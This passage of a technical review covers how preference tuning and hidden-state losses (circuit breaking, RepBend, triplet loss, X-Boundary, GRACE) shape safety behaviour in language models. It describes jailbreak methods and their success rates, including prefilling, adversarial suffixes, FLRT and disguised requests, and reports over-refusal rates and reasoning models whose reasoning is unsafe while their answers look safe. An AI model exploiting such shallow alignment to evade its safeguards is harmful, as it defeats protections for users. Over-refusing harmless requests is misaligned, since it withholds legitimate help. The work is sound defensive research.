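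The revision supports part of the original argument, because value vectors pointed in almost the same direction before and after DPO in all four models, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. But a diversion spread over every neuron does not fit easily with the idea of a thin barrier in front of a few bad components. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite findings that deleting a few thousand neurons stops a chat model from refusing, which suggests a much more concentrated mechanism. These findings may differ because refusing a request and avoiding rude words work differently inside a model.

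### A weight change that responds to unsafe requests

Whether a request is unsafe often depends on the combination of task and subject. "Design a bike" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless, but "design a bomb" is not. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language with this property so that they could control exactly what made an input unsafe.

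Each input in this language has task tokens, which correspond to "design", and text tokens, which correspond to "bike" or "bomb". A task token stands for a fixed rule that replaces every symbol with another, and the model must apply two such rules in turn to the text. A grammar generates the text from branches that are mostly safe or mostly unsafe. Each branch has its own list of safe and unsafe tasks, so the same task can be safe with one text and unsafe with another. The researchers first taught a small transformer to follow all instructions, then trained it to output a single "null" token, their stand-in for a refusal, whenever the combination of task and text was unsafe.

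They compared three ways of doing this second step. Supervised safety fine-tuning only raises the probability of the preferred output. Unlearning also lowers the probability of the unsafe output. DPO does both relative to a reference model. To see what each did to the model's internal vectors, they measured

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert,$$

where $a(x)$ is a layer's average perceptron output for input $x$, and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the means for unsafe and safe inputs. A positive value means that the input lies closer to the safe mean. All three methods produced distinct safe and unsafe clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The gap in average $\tau$ between safe and unsafe inputs was wider for DPO and unlearning than for supervised tuning. (The measure does not divide by the spread of the clusters, so longer vectors alone would widen the gap.)

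To find the cause, Jain and colleagues compared the perceptron's first weight matrix before and after safety tuning. If $W$ is the old matrix and $\Delta W$ is the change, the new output for a vector $x$ is $Wx + \Delta W x$. The outputs of $\Delta W$ lay largely in the null space of $W$'s transpose, which consists of the directions in which $W$ never produces output.

Suppose $W$ only produces vectors of the form $(a, 0)$. If $\Delta W$ adds $(0, 3)$ for unsafe inputs and almost nothing for safe ones, the safe outputs stay on the horizontal axis and the unsafe ones move off it. The outputs form two clusters, although $W$ has not changed and $\Delta W$ may be small. Similarly, in the trained models, $\Delta W$ responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, particularly after DPO.

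The researchers confirmed that $\Delta W$ affects behaviour by replacing the weights with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$ and varying $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moved the clusters apart. Raising it above 1 made the model with supervised tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

They imitated jailbreaks with four kinds of input. The first combined a safe task with an unsafe one, and the second mixed text from the safe and unsafe branches. The third used task tokens that had never appeared in safety tuning, much as an attacker might translate a request into a rare language. The fourth added optimised embeddings. Against a DPO-tuned model, success rates ranged from 31.5% for mixed tasks to 97.2% for mixed text. Successful jailbreaks lay nearer to the safe cluster than ordinary unsafe inputs did, and stronger attacks lay nearer still. $\Delta W$ had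 little effect on these jailbreaks, so the model processed them as it would a safe input.

Some of this resemblance follows from the study's design. When a jailbreak combines a safe task with an unsafe one, part of the input is safe. The analysis also covers only successful attacks, in which the model carries out the task as it does for safe inputs, so we would expect similar vectors in the deep layers. Still, the weak response of $\Delta W$ shows that the defence fails because these attacks barely activate it.

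The study also tested real models on 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and found similar clusters when it compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions. The chat versions differ from the originals by everything Meta did after pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

These results support the view that good preference tuning already separates safe from unsafe as much as they support the opposite view. DPO created separate clusters without any loss on hidden states, and they were further apart than those from supervised tuning. Jailbreaks were also harder to construct against the DPO model. However, the separation did not extend to disguised requests, and a contrastive loss trained on the same plain requests might well have the same gap.

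### The first few tokens

Another line of evidence concerns where in a response safety tuning has its effect. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, observed that a model can make a harmful response unlikely by suppressing only its opening. The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$\pi(h|x) = \pi(h_1|x) \times \pi(h_{>1}|x, h_1),$$

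the probability of the first token times that of the rest given the first. Suppose tuning lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.1. The harmful response is now 500 times less likely. But if an attacker supplies the first token, a technique known as prefilling, the probability of the rest is still 0.1. Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment. As a remedy, they trained on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made the tuned model differ more from the original on later tokens too.

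Two papers from 2026 try to explain why the effect stays near the start. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute it to gradient concentration and signal decay. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that shape it receive gradients from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes mainly through its own term, and its gradient is diluted as it passes through a long context. On harmful requests, they found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an aligned Llama 3.1 8B model and its base version fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 by the twentieth.

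Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler mechanism in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. The gradient for a token depends on the difference between its readout vector and the weighted average of all readout vectors. If the model already gives the token a probability near 1, the two are almost the same and the gradient nearly vanishes. Once a response has begun "I'm sorry, but I", even an untuned model can predict much of the rest, so training on those later tokens teaches it little. They prove that if the base model gives every token after some position a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradients of the token probabilities there are at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ when training begins. This suppresses the later terms in both supervised tuning and DPO.

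Real models meet that condition only loosely. On 256 harmful instructions, the average probability that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the next token rose sharply after the opening of the response but levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, the gradient on the token's score is still half its maximum. Both explanations predict the decline that Bach and colleagues measured, so the decline does not show which is right.

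Shallow alignment is a real defect of common safety training, but training on outputs can repair much of it. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more than the aligned one did. This reduced the success rate of an attack that supplied four opening tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%, with small changes on most tests of general ability. They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat with the same aim, and the success rate of attacks that searched for an adversarial suffix fell from 51.0% to 0.4%. The augmented data of Qi and colleagues reduced that rate to 1.6%. None of these methods used a loss on hidden states.

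### What happens as a response grows

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Bleeding Pathways* that hidden states for safe and harmful responses become less separable as generation proceeds, even though the additional text should make a harmful answer easier to recognise. The paper introduces DeepAlign, a method that trains hidden states to counteract this.

The first version of *Align in Depth* (2025) tested linear probes on pairs of requests, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless rewrite with similar wording. The probes were trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and they distinguished plain harmful requests from their harmless rewrites almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped to around 80% when both requests in each pair were disguised with the same jailbreak, such as a programming exercise. Each probe had at most about a hundred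 training examples for vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a better probe might be more accurate, but the same amount of data was enough for the plain requests.

They then trained a separate probe for every layer and token position in the responses. A typical jailbroken response first repeats the task and only later gives usable instructions. In the original model, probe accuracy fell from about the point where those instructions begin, although that is where one would expect the states to separate. The model's predictions fit this pattern. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the first token of a harmful response a very low probability, but it gave the second through eighth tokens about the same probability as the pretrained model did, and sometimes a higher one.

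DeepAlign trains the model to switch to a safe response partway through a harmful one. The input consists of a harmful request, the opening of a harmful response, and then a safe response. Let $H_{\text{bad}}$ be the reference model's hidden states on this text, and let $H_{\text{safe}}$ be its hidden states when it answers a harmless counterpart of the request. The loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the trained model's hidden states and the difference $H_{\text{safe}} - H_{\text{bad}}$, both on the last tokens of the harmful opening and on the safe response. Another term keeps the hidden states on harmless conversations from changing much.

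On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the success rate of the programming disguise fell from 89.81% to zero, and that of FLRT, an attack that optimises long prompts, from 94.61% to 5.96%. A model trained with circuit breaking still gave way to FLRT in 80.96% of cases. The DeepAlign model refused 10% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, slightly fewer than the original, while the circuit-breaking model refused 54%. Separability of the later tokens rose as well. (For this measurement, the researchers reused responses from the original model, because the defended one produced too few harmful responses of its own.)

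Pushing states away from harmful ones was not enough to make the model robust to attack. FLRT succeeded 80% of the time when the researchers only pushed states away from $H_{\text{bad}}$, and 92% of the time when they only pulled states towards $H_{\text{safe}}$. Probe accuracy also fell in both variants, so separability and robustness declined together. This does not establish that separation itself provided the protection, because DeepAlign also trains the states from which the model writes a safe continuation.

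The evidence that models lose track of harm also depends on which token's hidden state is examined. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at different points in a response. In a two-dimensional plot, the last generated token's states for harmful and harmless conversations remained mixed throughout. The researchers then inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn in the middle of the response. In the hidden state at that marker, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the response grew longer. The model could therefore gather the information from the context at the marker, but the last-token states did not express it clearly when the model was choosing the next word.

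Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, show a similar dependence on position. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts just before the reasoning begins and just before the final answer. In two open models from DeepSeek's reasoning series and in OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the two sets of states were only weakly separated before the reasoning and much more clearly separated before the answer.

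Zhou and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, not the reasoning. Their behavioural results partly fit this explanation. On 313 harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the DeepSeek series produced either unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer, but not both, 24% of the time. When an attacker wrote the opening of a Qwen model's reasoning, the share of safe reasoning fell from 91% to 53%, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99% to 88%.

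There are several reasons for caution. The state before the answer may separate the prompts better simply because it can draw on more text, including the reasoning. GPT-oss-20B also showed weak separation before reasoning, yet it reasoned safely on 99% of the prompts. The two DeepSeek models learned to reason through supervised training on a larger model's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so rewards for the final answer can have shaped them only indirectly. The study does not examine DPO, so it bears on preference losses only by analogy.

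### Harmful concepts behind a refusal

Comparing models that refuse equally well but were trained differently tests more directly whether harmful states stay reachable. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took pairs of Qwen1.5 models, trained one model in each pair on 1,000 harmful examples, and then gave both the same safety training. Both then had near-zero attack success rates on HarmBench. The researchers translated hidden states from the middle layers into lists of the 20 most strongly indicated words, and a judge counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it, such as "phishing".

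The model with the harmful history had more harmful words in its lists at all three sizes tested. It also stopped refusing sooner when both models received the same further harmful training. So safety training that produced the same refusals did not erase the internal difference between the models. The difference in word counts was small. Even in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it was largest, it was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. A model also has to represent what a request is about in order to refuse it, so harmful words behind a refusal are not in themselves a sign of danger. The safety training was supervised and used no preference loss.

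### How much a small change can do

The best reply to this case is that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights barely do. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, a tuned vector is still about eight degrees from the original, with a perpendicular component equal to 14% of its length. Small changes to thousands of vectors across dozens of layers can add up, and in GPT-2 they cut toxicity by more than half. In the artificial language, a weight change that hardly affected safe inputs was enough to make the model refuse unsafe ones. Lee, Jain and their colleagues did not train any model with a hidden-state loss, so it is unclear whether one would remove the harmful components or bypass them, as preference tuning does.

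How far into a response preference tuning reaches depends on how it is done. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered it by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. A staged version of the training lowered it by 9.0. DPO trains on the rejected response as well as the refusal, so it can act on harmful text well past the opening words. However, the measurement used responses similar to the training data, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

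Preference tuning can also spread safety across more of a model's neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko identify the neurons that respond most differently to matched harmful and harmless prompts, then gradually switch them off during preference optimization so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. Deleting three times as many neurons as before rarely jailbroke the resulting models, which also resisted many ordinary jailbreak prompts that were not used in training. The concentration of refusal in a few neurons therefore came from the earlier training, and a preference loss could reduce it once the model could no longer rely on those neurons.

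Finally, the evidence comes from small or old models. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and Jain and colleagues did most of their work on a small transformer trained on an artificial language. The largest model in any of these internal comparisons has 20 billion parameters. The studies that isolate DPO use toxic text or artificial symbols, while those that examine refusals in chat and reasoning models mostly involve other training methods or a mix of methods. A large model tuned with DPO on varied and disguised requests might show little of the unsafe processing that these studies found.

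## How losses on hidden states are built

Most methods that train hidden states for safety derive from circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. These methods run each text through two versions of a model, the frozen original and the one being trained. The loss moves the trained model's hidden states relative to the frozen model's. In the formulas below, $h_b$ and $h_h$ are the frozen model's hidden states for a benign and a harmful example, and $h'_b$ and $h'_h$ are the trained model's states for the same examples.

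Keeping both the frozen model and the trained model takes little more memory than keeping one. The trained model is the frozen model plus a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a set of small matrices whose products are added to the large weight matrices. Training changes only the adapter, so switching it off restores the frozen model.

### Circuit breakers

The loss has one term for harmful examples and one for benign ones:

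$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CB}} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_h, h'_h)\big) + c_r\, \lVert h_b - h'_b \rVert$$

The first term depends on the angle between a harmful state's old and new directions. Before the weight $c_s$ is applied, this term equals 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are 90° or more apart. The second term penalises any movement of a benign state.

Zou and colleagues cut the term off at zero because they want the new state to be as useless as possible to the processing that produces harmful text. A vector at right angles to the old state has no component along it, so later computations that depend on the old direction get no signal. If training continued to a cosine of −1, the new state would point in exactly the opposite direction, and later layers could recover the old information by reversing the sign.

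Simko and colleagues square the distance in the benign term when they restate this loss, while the original uses the plain distance. The difference matters for small drifts, because the pull back to the old position is equally strong at any plain distance but very weak under a squared distance when the state has moved only a little.

At step $t$ of $T$, the weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ are $\alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and $\alpha t/2T$, so at first only the term that pushes on harmful states has any weight, and by the last step both terms have the same weight. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) re-implemented the method with 500 training steps because its models needed longer training than the original paper had suggested. It describes the method as pushing harmful states off the data manifold, the region where the states of ordinary text lie. The upper layers then receive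 vectors unlike those they learned to process, and the output becomes incoherent.

RMU, an earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge, drives the unwanted states towards a fixed random vector multiplied by a large constant, which needs a lot of tuning. Zou and colleagues also tried random vectors as targets. Training towards a constant random vector of length 1 failed to converge. Drawing a new random vector at each step worked if the vectors were positive but failed if they were centred on zero, probably because positive vectors push the states in roughly the same direction at each step, while centred ones cancel out.

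Cosine similarity ignores length, so the push term does not control the length of the harmful states. This length often rose dramatically once the circuit breaker took effect, although no part of the loss was designed to increase it.

Simko and colleagues point out that circuit breaking resembles the pair loss that Hadsell and colleagues introduced in 2006. If the distance is one minus the cosine and the margin is 1, the older loss stops pushing dissimilar pairs apart at a right angle, as circuit breaking does, though it also squares the remaining gap to the margin. Circuit breaking's pairs are unusual because both members come from the same text, one processed by the old model and the other by the new one. The pair is treated as similar if the text is benign and dissimilar if it is harmful.

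### RepBend and its unlimited push

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, started from activation steering. This technique takes the difference between a model's hidden states for safe and unsafe prompts and adds it to the states, or subtracts it, while the model is running. They turned the same vector arithmetic into a training loss, RepBend:

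$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RB}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h'_b - h_b \rVert - \alpha \lVert h'_h - h_h \rVert - \beta\, \overline{\cos}(A) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}$$

The first term keeps benign states in place, and the second rewards distance between a harmful state and its old position. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities on benign text, so it grows when the trained model answers ordinary requests differently. $A$ is a set of the trained model's states on unsafe requests, and $\overline{\cos}(A)$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of states in $A$.

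The set $A$ contains unsafe requests followed by either harmful answers or safe ones, which are typically refusals. The first term treats the safe answers as benign and holds their states near their old positions. The term that makes all the states in $A$ similar should therefore move the harmful answers' states towards those of the refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues intend it to produce a single "refusal-like" direction, whereas circuit breaking doesn't specify a direction for harmful states to move towards.

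The researchers illustrate the result with a request for a deceptive email. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the email, while the RepBend version refused with high confidence. When the researchers forced its response to begin with the opening of the email, it continued with random tokens at low confidence.

The second term has no lower limit. The gradient of a distance has length 1 wherever the state is, so the push on harmful states is as strong at 1,000 units as at 1. The pull on benign states is also constant. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the push and the pull are equally strong. Ignoring the other two terms, any change to the weights that moves harmful states further from their old positions than it moves benign ones then lowers the loss, and repeating the change lowers it again.

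Simko and colleagues note that the loss would tend to minus infinity if training did not stop, which makes it hard to choose when to stop and how to balance the weights. Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to its settings, particularly the weights of the loss terms. Some of the movement may also have little effect, because attention and the multi-layer perceptron each rescale their input to a standard size. When a harmful state is already very long, lengthening it further lowers the loss but hardly changes what the next layers receive.

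### The triplet method

Simko and colleagues began with four properties they wanted the trained states to have. Benign states should stay near their old positions, although keeping the most likely next tokens the same matters most. Harmful states should move away from their old positions, because those positions still carry harmful meaning if the rest of the space keeps its layout. Harmful and benign states should be far apart in the new model. Finally, harmful states should be close to one another, so that the model cannot tailor a detailed answer to each harmful request and instead gives a uniform response, such as a refusal or warning.

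Circuit breaking lacks both the separation and the clustering, and RepBend adds only the clustering.

Each step of the triplet method draws a batch of benign and a batch of harmful examples, each made up of a prompt and a response, and runs both models on them. It then averages the trained model's harmful states to get a centre,

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h'_{h,i},$$

and computes two triplet losses. For one harmful and one benign example they are

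$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_h, c) - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_b, h_b) - d(h'_b, c) + m_b\big).$$

In the harmful loss, the anchor is the new harmful state, the positive is the centre and the negative is the old harmful state. The loss reaches zero when the new state is closer to the centre than to its old position by at least the margin $m_h$. In the benign loss, the anchor is the new benign state, the positive is its own old position and the negative is the harmful centre. The full loss averages both over the batch and adds a KL term on the benign examples:

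$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmful}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Both triplet losses stop at zero, which gives benign states some freedom to move. If $m_b = 6$ and a benign state is 10 units from the harmful centre, it can drift up to 4 units from its old position without adding to the triplet loss. Circuit breaking would penalise any drift. The triplet method relies on its KL term to prevent damage. This term compares outputs, so a benign state can move as long as the model's predictions stay the same. The KL term also has the largest weight, with $\gamma = 0.9$ against $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

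For Llama 3 8B, Simko and colleagues trained on states from layers 20 to 31 for 1,100 steps with a batch size of 16. They measured distance with a balanced mix of Euclidean distance and cosine distance (one minus the cosine). The margins were 500 for benign states and 1,500 for harmful ones. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so if "balanced" means equal weights, Euclidean distance must account for almost all of either margin.

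The circuit-breaking loss is a special case of the triplet loss. If both distances to the centre are set to zero, the distance between the old and new harmful states is cosine distance, and $m_h = 1$, the harmful loss becomes $\max(0,\ 1 - (1 - \cos(h_h, h'_h)))$, which is the term from circuit breaking. If $m_b = 0$ as well, the benign loss is the distance between the old and new benign states.

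The triplet loss approximates RepBend if it measures the pull towards the harmful centre by angle and the push from the old position by Euclidean distance, with $m_h$ so large that the loss never reaches its floor. The margin is then a constant that does not affect the gradient. If $\mu$ is the mean of $n$ harmful states after scaling each to length 1, RepBend's average cosine over pairs is $(n\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 1)/(n-1)$, while the average cosine between each state and $\mu$ is $\lVert\mu\rVert$. Both increase as the states align, so they favour the same arrangement, but their gradients differ in size. RepBend's average also includes the states of refusals, which the triplet version leaves out.

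### Hard negatives

Like the easy triplets in *FaceNet*, plain harmful requests that a chat model already refuses are of limited use for training, because the model's hidden states on them may mostly reflect the refusal it is about to give. Zou and colleagues addressed this by deleting the request and keeping the harmful response.

Simko and colleagues instead attack the model during training. They insert a small linear module between two layers and train it to make the model produce harmful responses. While the module is active, the model's states on harmful examples are hard negatives, harmful states that closely resemble benign ones. They then train the defence on these states and retrain the attack module on the updated model.

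In the experiments, a new attack module was inserted every 30 steps at a random layer between 0 and 20, and updated once every two steps of defence training. The attack supplied 30% of the harmful states, and the rest came from the ordinary examples. Changing the layer matters because a defence trained against an attack at one layer could learn to counter only that attack. Training this version took up to 12 hours on one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI processor.

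### One training step with invented numbers

The following vectors are invented and have two coordinates instead of 4,096. They represent two harmful states and one benign state shortly after the start of training, because at the first step the trained and frozen states coincide and a push away from the old position has no definite direction. The distance is Euclidean, the margins are $m_h = 4$ and $m_b = 6$, both triplet losses have a weight of 1, and there is no KL term.

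| | Frozen state | Trained state before the step | Trained state after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 5) | (0.75, 5.25) |
| Harmful 2 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 5) | (−0.75, 5.25) |
| Benign | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3.3, 0.1) |

The centre of the trained harmful states is $(0, 5)$, which is 1 unit from each of them. The first harmful state is 2 units from its old position, so its loss is $1 - 2 + 4 = 3$. The second is 3 units from its old position, so its loss is $1 - 3 + 4 = 2$, and the average harmful loss is 2.5. The benign state has drifted 1 unit and is 5 units from the centre, so its loss is $1 - 5 + 6 = 2$. The total of the average harmful loss and the benign loss is 4.5.

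For the first harmful state, the pull towards the centre points left, along $(-1, 0)$, and the push away from the old position points up, along $(0, 1)$. Averaging over two examples halves both vectors. With a step size of 0.5 and the centre held fixed during the step, the state moves by $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-1, 1) = (-0.25, 0.25)$. The second state moves the same distance up and to the right.

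For the benign state, the pull towards its old position is $(0, -1)$ and the push away from the centre is $(0.6, -0.8)$. Together they move it by $0.5 \times (0.6, -1.8) = (0.3, -0.9)$. The new centre is $(0, 5.25)$. The average harmful loss has fallen to 1.99 and the benign loss to 0.20, for a total of about 2.19. The benign state is now nearer to its old position but slightly to the right of it, because the push is partly sideways.

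In real training, the states cannot move independently like this. Each gradient step changes the shared weights, which moves all three states at once, and one state's movement can partly undo another's.

Circuit breaking would move the same harmful states differently. The states have mostly grown longer, so the cosines between their old and new directions are still 0.99 and 0.96, close to the maximum. If the states could move freely, circuit breaking would turn the first to the left until it was at right angles to its old direction, $(1, 3)$, and the second to the right until it was at right angles to its old direction, $(-1, 2)$. The angle between them would grow from 45 to 135 degrees, and the second would end up about 27 degrees from the old direction of the benign state. With 4,096 dimensions there is far more room, so a harmful state is much less likely to end up this close to a benign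 one, but the loss does not rule it out.

RepBend's push would move both harmful states straight up. A step from $(1, 5)$ would be as long as a step from $(1, 500)$.

### Separating harmful states from harmless neighbours

Some harmless requests have hidden states close to those of harmful requests. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about the harmful effects of methamphetamine on the body. They plotted the states of such borderline requests and their answers after four kinds of safety training, including DPO and circuit breaking, and found some mixed in with the harmful states. They argue that training which disrupts harmful states also disrupts these, so the model refuses questions it should answer.

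X-Boundary keeps both terms of circuit breaking and adds a third:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sep}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h'_r, h_b)\big)$$

Here $h'_r$ is the trained model's state for a refusal of a harmful request, and $h_b$ is the frozen model's state for a borderline request with a helpful answer. The term contains no harmful answer. Lu and colleagues reason that the other two terms will move most harmful states to where the refusals are, so moving the refusals away from the borderline requests also moves the harmful states away from them. The circuit-breaking term does not guarantee that harmful states end up near the refusals, since a harmful state can satisfy it in any direction at a right angle to the frozen model's state for the same input.

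The new term pushes the hidden states of refusals to move, so it also conflicts with the term that holds benign states in place, which covers refusals too. As in circuit breaking, the loss weights favour movement early in training and stability later.

*Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* (Zhao, Wang and Shen, 2026) takes a more direct approach, called ES2, which enlarges the distance between the hidden states of harmful and safe requests. Earlier work had found that a flat boundary typically separates the two groups, and attackers have exploited this by shifting a harmful request's state towards the safe side. A KL term keeps the trained model's outputs on harmless inputs close to those of the original model.

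Widening the gap between groups of hidden states could plausibly help if an attacker can move a state only so far, because a wider gap is then harder to cross. But doubling the length of every state doubles every distance without helping, since the angles stay the same and the rescaling at the next layer cancels the effect. The gap has to grow relative to the length and spread of the states. A KL term does not enforce this, because it is zero whenever the outputs stay the same.

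The newest of these designs, GOAL, focuses on over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the last-token states of Llama 2 7B Chat in two dimensions. Harmful requests and harmless ones that the model tends to refuse were distinguishable at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separate in the full space. GOAL combines ordinary supervised training on the correct responses with a margin-based contrastive loss between these two groups of requests.

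GOAL also changes the gradients of the supervised loss. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful requests, which train the model to refuse, share a few dominant directions. These gradients were more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless request that sounds harmful than to the gradient for answering it correctly. If the columns of $V$ are the dominant directions, GOAL replaces the gradient $g$ of such a harmless request with $g - VV^{\top}g$, which removes the part along those directions. The model can then learn to answer these requests without updates along the directions it uses most for learning to refuse.

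### Which layers and which tokens

A loss on the states of layer 20 can train only the weights up to layer 20, because later layers do not affect those states. The advantage of a late layer is therefore that the loss can train more of the weights, and it also acts closer to the output. The advantage of an early or middle layer is that the disturbance passes through many more layers before it reaches the output, although those layers may also compensate for it.

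Circuit breaking computes its loss on hidden states from layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3 8B. Yousefpour and colleagues expected the middle and later layers to matter most for generating output, and RepBend worked best from layer 20 onwards. When they translated each layer's state into a next-token prediction, the original model's confidence in a harmful response rose sharply in the later layers. They saw little difference when they took vectors from different points within a layer, such as just after attention.

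GOAL applies its contrastive loss only at the final layer. Chen and colleagues reason that contrastive targets aren't needed at every layer because the final state directly governs the next token. In their plots, the two groups already look separate in the middle of the model but overlap near the end, which is another reason to apply the loss there. But a final-layer loss can succeed by changing only the last steps of the computation, so it gives less assurance about the earlier layers.

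The last token of the prompt is the position that requires the fewest resources, because it needs only one vector per layer and no response. GOAL uses this position, which suits distinguishing between requests. It protects less against an attacker who writes the opening of the response, because the model then generates its next words from later hidden states. Using the tokens of harmful responses addresses that attack but requires harmful responses to train on. Zou and colleagues also argue that a set of harmful outputs is easier to cover than all the prompts that might elicit them.

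### Distance and margin

Cosine distance has a fixed range, so the same margin makes sense at any layer and in any model. It also suits networks that rescale vectors before using them. But it does not constrain vector length, which allowed circuit breaking to lengthen harmful states.

Euclidean distance takes vector length into account but depends on the scale of the vectors, so a margin of 1,500 may be sensible for one model and unreachable or trivial for another. Simko and colleagues combine Euclidean distance with cosine similarity because cosine similarity captures similarity of meaning but misses scale, which they consider important in hidden-state spaces.

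A small margin lets the push stop early, which protects ordinary behaviour but may leave harmful states within reach of an attack. A large margin prolongs the push on harmful states, so the other loss terms have to limit the damage to ordinary behaviour. RepBend in effect has an infinite margin, so the number of training steps determines how far the push goes. The table shows how four of the methods handle these choices.

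| Method | Harmful states move away from | Harmful states move towards | The push stops | Benign behaviour is protected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Their old directions | No set target | At a right angle | Distance from old states |
| RepBend | Their old positions | One another and refusals | When training ends | Distance from old states, KL on outputs |
| X-Boundary | Their old directions | Refusals, indirectly | At a right angle | Distance from old states, separation of refusals from borderline requests |
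| Triplet method | Their old positions | The batch's harmful centre | When the margin is met | Triplet loss on benign states, KL on outputs |

### Incoherence or refusal

Circuit breaking aims only to make a harmful state useless, so the model may produce nonsense. This works even in the middle of a response, where a refusal would be an unusual continuation. But if the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the user may get nonsense instead of an annoying but readable refusal. Simko and colleagues warn that incoherent output could itself cause harm in some critical settings.

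A refusal gives the user a clear reply, but the method needs a way to move harmful states toward refusal. RepBend relies on similarity to the states of refusals, and DeepAlign trains on safe continuations of harmful openings. Zou and colleagues suggest two other, untested targets: a direction associated with refusal, and the embedding of the end-of-response token, which might make the model stop.

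The triplet method's target is less definite. The loss pulls the harmful states toward a common centre, which changes with every batch and as the model trains. No term in the loss connects that centre with refusing, so the states could gather anywhere far enough from their old positions and from the benign states. If the method works, the model's replies to harmful requests are likely to be uniform, but they could be nonsense instead of refusals.

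A separate detector could make incoherent output more acceptable. The sudden change in a broken state's direction and length is easy to measure, so Zou and colleagues propose a probe that detects it, stops the model and tells the user that the system has classified the request as harmful.

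## How preference and hidden-state terms are combined

A developer who has both preference pairs and examples labelled safe or unsafe can train on both. The simplest way is to add a hidden-state loss to a preference loss and minimise the sum. Another is to first train the model to separate safe and unsafe examples in its hidden states, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses whose hidden states fall in the safe region. Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden states during training but scores only the output, so it needs no hidden-state loss.

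### GRACE: a preference loss plus two distance terms

Khanna and colleagues built GRACE (Geometric Representation-Aware Contrastive Enhancement) in June 2025, after finding that DPO did little against their attacks. They trained models with DPO on preference pairs drawn from ALKALI, their benchmark of 9,000 adversarial prompts. This lowered the attack success rate from 67.4% to 63.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 65.1% to 61.7% on DeepSeek 7B. They attribute the small reduction to the models' hidden states, where responses to jailbreaks still lay close to safe responses after DPO.

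GRACE first reduces a prompt $x$ and response $y$ to a single vector, a weighted average over the layers:

$$\tilde h(x,y) = \sum_{l} w_l\, h_l(x,y), \qquad w_l = \frac{e^{a_l}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

A softmax turns the trainable numbers $a_l$ into the weights $w_l$. All tokens count equally. After training, the weights were highest for layers 12 to 20.

The loss has three terms. The first is a relaxed version of DPO,

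$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)} - \rho\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right),$$

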